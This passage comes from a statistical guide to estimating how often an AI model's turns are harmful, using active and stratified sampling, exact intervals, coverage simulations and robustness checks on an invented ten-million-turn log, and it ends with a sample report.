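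Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, try to prevent such losses by blending the two kinds of sampling. Their recommended version makes each probability proportional to

*π*^(1 − *ρ*) × *u*^*ρ*,

where *π* is the active probability, *u* is the uniform one, and *ρ* runs from 0 for fully active to 1 for fully uniform. They estimate how large the predictor's errors are, then choose the *ρ* that minimises the variance while allowing for mistakes in those error estimates. If the developer can estimate the best *ρ* accurately, the blend is at least as precise as either extreme in large samples. In experiments on political surveys, census incomes and annotated text, it was almost never worse than either, whereas standard active sampling was sometimes much worse than uniform.

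At *ρ* = ½, the blend turns sampling in proportion to risk into sampling in proportion to its square root, which is useful for rare failures. But finding the right *ρ* is harder, because Li and colleagues estimate the errors from an initial batch of labels. Like a small pilot for Neyman allocation, that batch would probably contain none of the failures that the judge missed, so a developer is probably better off setting a floor in advance.

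### Labels for an odds ratio

Estimating the effect of conversation length requires labeling a different mix of records than estimating the overall rate. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) derives the best sampling probabilities for estimating an odds ratio. When failures are rare, these probabilities are proportional to *e* divided by the number of failures in the record's group. The log has 20 failures in very long conversations and 980 elsewhere, so a turn from a very long conversation should be 49 times as likely to be sampled as a turn from elsewhere with an equally uncertain prediction.

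OPAL learns a smooth curve that converts each record's uncertainty score into a labelling probability, choosing the curve that minimises the estimated variance within the budget. Smoothing prevents a few badly wrong scores from producing extremely small probabilities.

Ma and Candès tested OPAL on 19,596 chest X-ray patients, comparing the odds of an enlarged heart in patients under 40 with the odds in those 40 or over. With labels for 10–20% of patients, OPAL's estimate was about as precise as one from a uniform sample nearly three times as large that used only human labels. OPAL also improved precision in a study of a breast cancer subtype, even though the predictor missed many cases in the smaller group. Its 90% intervals reached their target coverage in both studies. In a third test, on protein structures, the intervals from both OPAL and standard active sampling sometimes undercovered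 with fewer than 500 labels.

We can apply the same principle to our log without learning a curve, by crossing the judge's verdict with conversation length. If the judge is equally accurate in very long conversations and in others, the best split is to label all 28 or so flagged turns from very long conversations, about 3,360 unflagged turns from them, and about 1,440 flagged and 15,170 unflagged turns from other conversations. The standard error for the log odds ratio would be about 0.29, compared with 0.44 for the earlier design based on the risk score. Again, about 86% of samples would contain no failures from the largest group, so a normal interval would often be too narrow.

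### Checking results as labels arrive

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines active labelling with a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the developer checks it.

One or more judges evaluate each new record, and a random draw determines whether a person also labels it. After an initial period of uniform sampling, the probability of requesting a human label is proportional to that label's estimated standard deviation, with a fixed minimum. The method then uses both the human labels and the judges' verdicts to bet against each candidate rate, much like the betting intervals described earlier. The method is valid even if the judges are inaccurate.

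On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval width of 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. Gao and colleagues also tested it on the political leaning of articles and on misinformation in headlines.

The guarantee would also hold for rare failures, but the interval might be too wide to be useful. A width of 0.10 is a thousand times our failure rate. The initial period in their experiments lasts until 30 labels are available, and 30 random turns from our log would contain 0.003 failures on average. The method would then have almost no information about where failures occur, so its ability to find them would depend largely on the minimum probability.

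### The failure rates tested

The published coverage results mostly come from outcomes far more common than 1 in 10,000:

| Work | Outcome | How common | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated correct answers | 0% to 100%, in steps of 5 points | Close to the 95% target |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated human labels | 10% to 90% | Close to the 90% target, or above it |
| Ma and Candès | Enlarged heart | 33% overall, 14% in younger patients | Met the 90% target |
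| Ma and Candès | Breast cancer subtype | 17% | Met the 90% target |
| Wu and colleagues | Card fraud | 0.16% | 63–82% for active methods, against a 95% target |

The lowest nonzero rate in Lee and colleagues' simulations is 500 times ours, and the lowest in Chen and colleagues' is 1,000 times ours. Li and colleagues give no rates in their main text, but their outcomes, such as approval of a presidential candidate's message, are clearly not rare.

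The card-fraud test is the closest to our problem, and active intervals failed on it. Even so, its frauds were about 16 times as common as failures in the invented log, and a uniform sample at the smallest budget would have contained five or six frauds instead of two.

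## Checking an interval before reporting it

A reviewer can catch many unreliable intervals with a few simple counts. Take two samples from the invented log, both drawn with Neyman allocation, so that a high-risk failure has a weight of 30 and a low-risk failure a weight of 594. Both contain 27 high-risk failures, but only one contains a low-risk failure:

| | No low-risk failure | One low-risk failure |
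|---|---|---|
| Estimated failures in the log (truth: 1,000) | 810 | 1,400 |
| Share of the estimate from the largest record | 4% | 42% |
| Share from the largest five records | 19% | 51% |
| Estimate without the largest record | 780 | 810 |
| Low-risk turns labelled | 16,664 | 16,664 |
| Normal 95% interval | 510 to 1,110 | 200 to 2,600 |
| Exact stratum limits | 530 to 3,630 | 530 to 4,750 |

The reviewer should go through five checks in order. The thresholds are rules of thumb.

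1. Count the failures in each stratum, since a stratum with none adds nothing to the estimated standard error. If any stratum has fewer than about ten, use exact stratum limits instead of a normal or bootstrap interval. Both samples fail this check.
2. Find the share of the estimate that comes from the largest record and from the largest five. The relative standard error is roughly at least as large as the largest record's share, so 42% is a warning. If one record supplies more than 10%, or five supply more than half, have someone else label those records again and check their weights. At Pinterest, when a heavily viewed violation keeps turning up in the daily samples, Dobi and colleagues have experts decide whether it reflects an unclear policy, a new threat or a labelling mistake.
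3. Remove each of those records in turn and recompute the estimate. For a total, this mostly repeats the previous check, but an odds ratio can change far more than the weights suggest. If a removal would reverse a decision, report the estimate with and without the record. Don't delete a correctly labelled record, because the weighted estimate is unbiased only if it includes every sampled failure.
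4. Count the labelled records in the parts of the log with low inclusion probabilities. If none of them failed, multiply their weight by three to get an upper limit on the failures there. Here the limit is about 1,780, more than twice the estimate. If that is too many to leave open, label more low-risk turns. Lowering the limit to 810 would take about 36,700 low-risk labels.
5. Compare two interval methods that can fail in different ways. If their limits lead to different conclusions, report the interval with guaranteed coverage and simulate the coverage of the other.

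The sample with no low-risk failure easily passes the second and third checks, which can't detect failures that the sample missed.

If a normal interval and a bootstrap interval agree, that is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because neither accounts for those missed failures. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) estimates that standard *t* intervals need roughly 5,000 observations from a skewed population before the chance of missing the true value on each side is within 10% of its stated value. That figure appears to be for an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2. Failure labels at a rate of 1 in 10,000 have a skewness of about 100. The required sample grows with the square of the skewness, so meeting the same standard would take about 12.5 million labels, more than the whole log contains.

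When Pinterest updates its risk score, Dobi and colleagues also estimate the failure rate with both the old and new scores, and expect the two estimates to agree within their statistical uncertainty. A large difference could indicate a mistake in the weights, but agreement can't rule out violations that both scores miss.

### Simulating coverage

The developer never learns whether the interval for a real log contains the truth. In an artificial log with known failures, a computer can check this thousands of times:

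1. Build an artificial log with the real number of turns in each stratum. Choose how many failures each stratum contains, including some that the risk score misses, and record the true total.
2. Draw a sample using exactly the real design.
3. Label the sample. If a judge supplied the real labels, add errors at the judge's estimated rates.
4. Compute the interval with the same code that will produce the published one.
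5. Record whether the interval contains the true total and, if not, whether it is too low or too high.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. The share of intervals that contain the true total is the estimated coverage.
7. Change the number of failures that the score misses and start again.

With two strata and correct labels, the program can draw the two failure counts directly from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement, instead of storing ten million turns. If records have individual weights or failures cluster by user, the artificial log must include those weights or clusters too.

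Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, treat a simulation as an experiment with its own sampling error. If the true coverage is *c*, the standard error of the estimated coverage after *R* repetitions is

√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*R*).

If an interval's true coverage is 95%, a simulation with 1,900 repetitions estimates that coverage with a standard error of half a percentage point. *Inference procedures in sequential trial emulation with survival outcomes* (2024) calculates that 211 repetitions give 1.5 points. About 260 repetitions are enough to distinguish 95% from 90%. With that many, a standard test at the 5% level would reject 95% coverage about nine times in ten if the true coverage were 90%. With 1,000 repetitions, the estimate would usually fall between 93.6% and 96.4% if the true coverage were 95%, and between 88.1% and 91.9% if it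 were 90%. Of 100 medical statistics articles with simulations that Morris and colleagues reviewed, 93 did not mention this kind of standard error.

The simulation has to keep samples that contain no failures. Discarding such samples under uniform sampling would raise the normal interval's apparent coverage from 86% to over 99%. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) fixed the number of repetitions in advance and never redrew a data set, even when it contained no events. Morris and colleagues also recommend saving the state of the random-number generator before each repetition, so that anyone can recreate a sample that made the program fail.

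### How many missed failures to include

For Neyman allocation, we can calculate what a long simulation would find. Each row assumes 800 high-risk failures and the same 20,000 labels:

| Failures the risk score misses | Samples with no low-risk failure | Coverage of the normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94% |
| 50 | 92% | 93% |
| 200 | 71% | 81% |
| 500 | 43% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 81% |
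| 2,000 | 3% | 86% |

Coverage is worst when the score misses an intermediate number of failures, such as 500, because the sample often contains none of them and the estimate is then far too low. When the score misses very few failures, leaving them out of the sample hardly changes the estimate. When it misses a thousand or more, most samples contain at least one, and its large weight widens the interval. Exact stratum limits would have coverage of about 98% or more in every row.

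A developer who built the artificial log only from observed failures would see just the first row. If the sample had no low-risk failure, copying each record according to its weight would create a log with about 810 high-risk failures and no others. Coverage in the simulation would then be about 94%, although the design's real coverage is 81%. The bootstrap has the same limitation. Morris and colleagues warn that resampling a data set gives results for a population with exactly the characteristics of that data set.

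The simulation should therefore vary the number of missed failures from zero up to the largest number that the sample can't rule out, which is about 1,780 here. The developer should judge the interval by its worst coverage in that range.

To find out why coverage is low, Morris and colleagues suggest also counting how often the intervals contain the average estimate. If the developer spent all 20,000 labels on high-risk turns, the intervals would contain the average estimate of 800 about 95% of the time but the true total of 1,000 only about 7% of the time. That pattern suggests bias, which more labels of the same kind would not fix. Under Neyman allocation, the average estimate equals the true total, so low coverage comes from the intervals.

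### How few records could overturn a regression

Removing records one at a time can miss a small group that jointly determines a regression result. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the smallest share of the data whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Trying every group is impractical, since checking every group of four among 400 records would take over 33 years at one second per regression.

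They instead calculate an *influence score* for each record, which is the rate at which the estimate changes as the record's weight moves away from 1. In a linear regression through the origin with one feature *x*, the score is

*x* × residual / (sum of *x*² over all records),

so influential records combine an unusual feature with a surprising outcome. The method sorts the scores, removes the records that push hardest towards the current conclusion, and refits the regression without them. If the refit reverses the conclusion, the developer knows for certain that removing those records is enough. If it doesn't, a different small group might still do so.

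Broderick and colleagues applied this to a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated that access to credit changed business profits by −4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4. Removing 15 households gave +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain.

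The change of sign is not very surprising, since the original estimate was well within one standard error of zero. But the method can also reverse the sign of precise estimates. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, coverage raised the share of people who said their health was not poor by 9.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8. Removing 155 people, 0.66% of the sample, made the estimated effect slightly negative.

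Removing a small share of the records can change an estimate substantially even when its standard error is small. The squared robust standard error is approximately the sum of the squared influence scores, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scores of any *M* records add up to at most about √*M* standard errors. Removing one record can therefore move the estimate by up to about one standard error, and removing 155 can move it by up to about 12. As a data set grows, the standard error shrinks, but 1% of the data contains more records, so removing 1% can still move the estimate by just as much.

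When a result fails this test, Broderick and colleagues recommend being more cautious about applying it to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding it. This advice applies to a developer who wants to use one month's log to predict the next.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to leaderboards that use a form of logistic regression to rank models from pairwise votes. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Changing the top model on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, took removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because its questions and annotators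 are better. They also found that rankings are more fragile when the leading scores are close, so the Chatbot Arena result may only reflect that its top two models were nearly equal.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) presents a newer method that handles millions of records and suggests using it to look for duplicated or contaminated data.

When failures are rare, a developer should report the number of failures removed alongside the percentage of labels removed. In the design that crosses risk score with conversation length, a typical sample has 17 failures in very long conversations and an odds ratio of about 24. Bringing the odds ratio below 1 would require removing all 17 failures. They make up only 0.085% of the 20,000 labels, so the percentage alone would make the result look very fragile.

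Refitting also matters more when failures are rare. In the leverage sample with only one failure outside very long conversations, removing that failure and refitting would raise the odds ratio from 20 to infinity, but the influence score predicts a rise to only about 54.

### A completed report

The following report uses the Neyman sample with no low-risk failure:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of assistant turns that meet the written definition of a harmful output |
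| Log | 10,000,000 turns from one model version in one month |
| Exclusions | None |
| Design | Random samples of 3,336 from 100,000 high-risk turns and 16,664 from 9,900,000 others. We chose the split before labelling, assuming that the score misses 20% of failures. |
| Labels | One human label per turn, treated as correct. Annotators skipped no turns. |
| Failures found | 27 high-risk, 0 low-risk |
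| Estimate | 810 failures, or 0.81 per 10,000 turns |
| 95% interval | 530 to 3,630 failures, or 0.53 to 3.63 per 10,000 turns |
| Interval method | Clopper–Pearson limits for each stratum, added together. We fixed the division of the 5% error before labelling. |
| Largest weights | 30 for every failure found. The largest record supplies 4% of the estimate and the largest five supply 19%. A low-risk failure would have had a weight of 594. |
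| Coverage check | About 98% or more with 0 to 2,000 failures missed by the score |
| Known gaps | Up to about 1,780 low-risk failures could remain unseen. We did not measure labelling errors or count affected users. The sample has only about 20 turns from very long conversations, too few to estimate the effect of length. The interval does not cover later months or other models. |

The developer should also keep the records behind the report. For each daily run, Pinterest stores the sampled items and their weights, the labels, and the versions of the policy, prompt and labelling model, so staff can audit any published figure.

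Suppose the next month's sample again contained 27 high-risk failures, plus one low-risk failure. That single record would raise the estimate by 73%, from 810 to 1,400. The new interval, 530 to 4,750, contains the entire old interval, so the developer would have no good evidence that the model had become more harmful.
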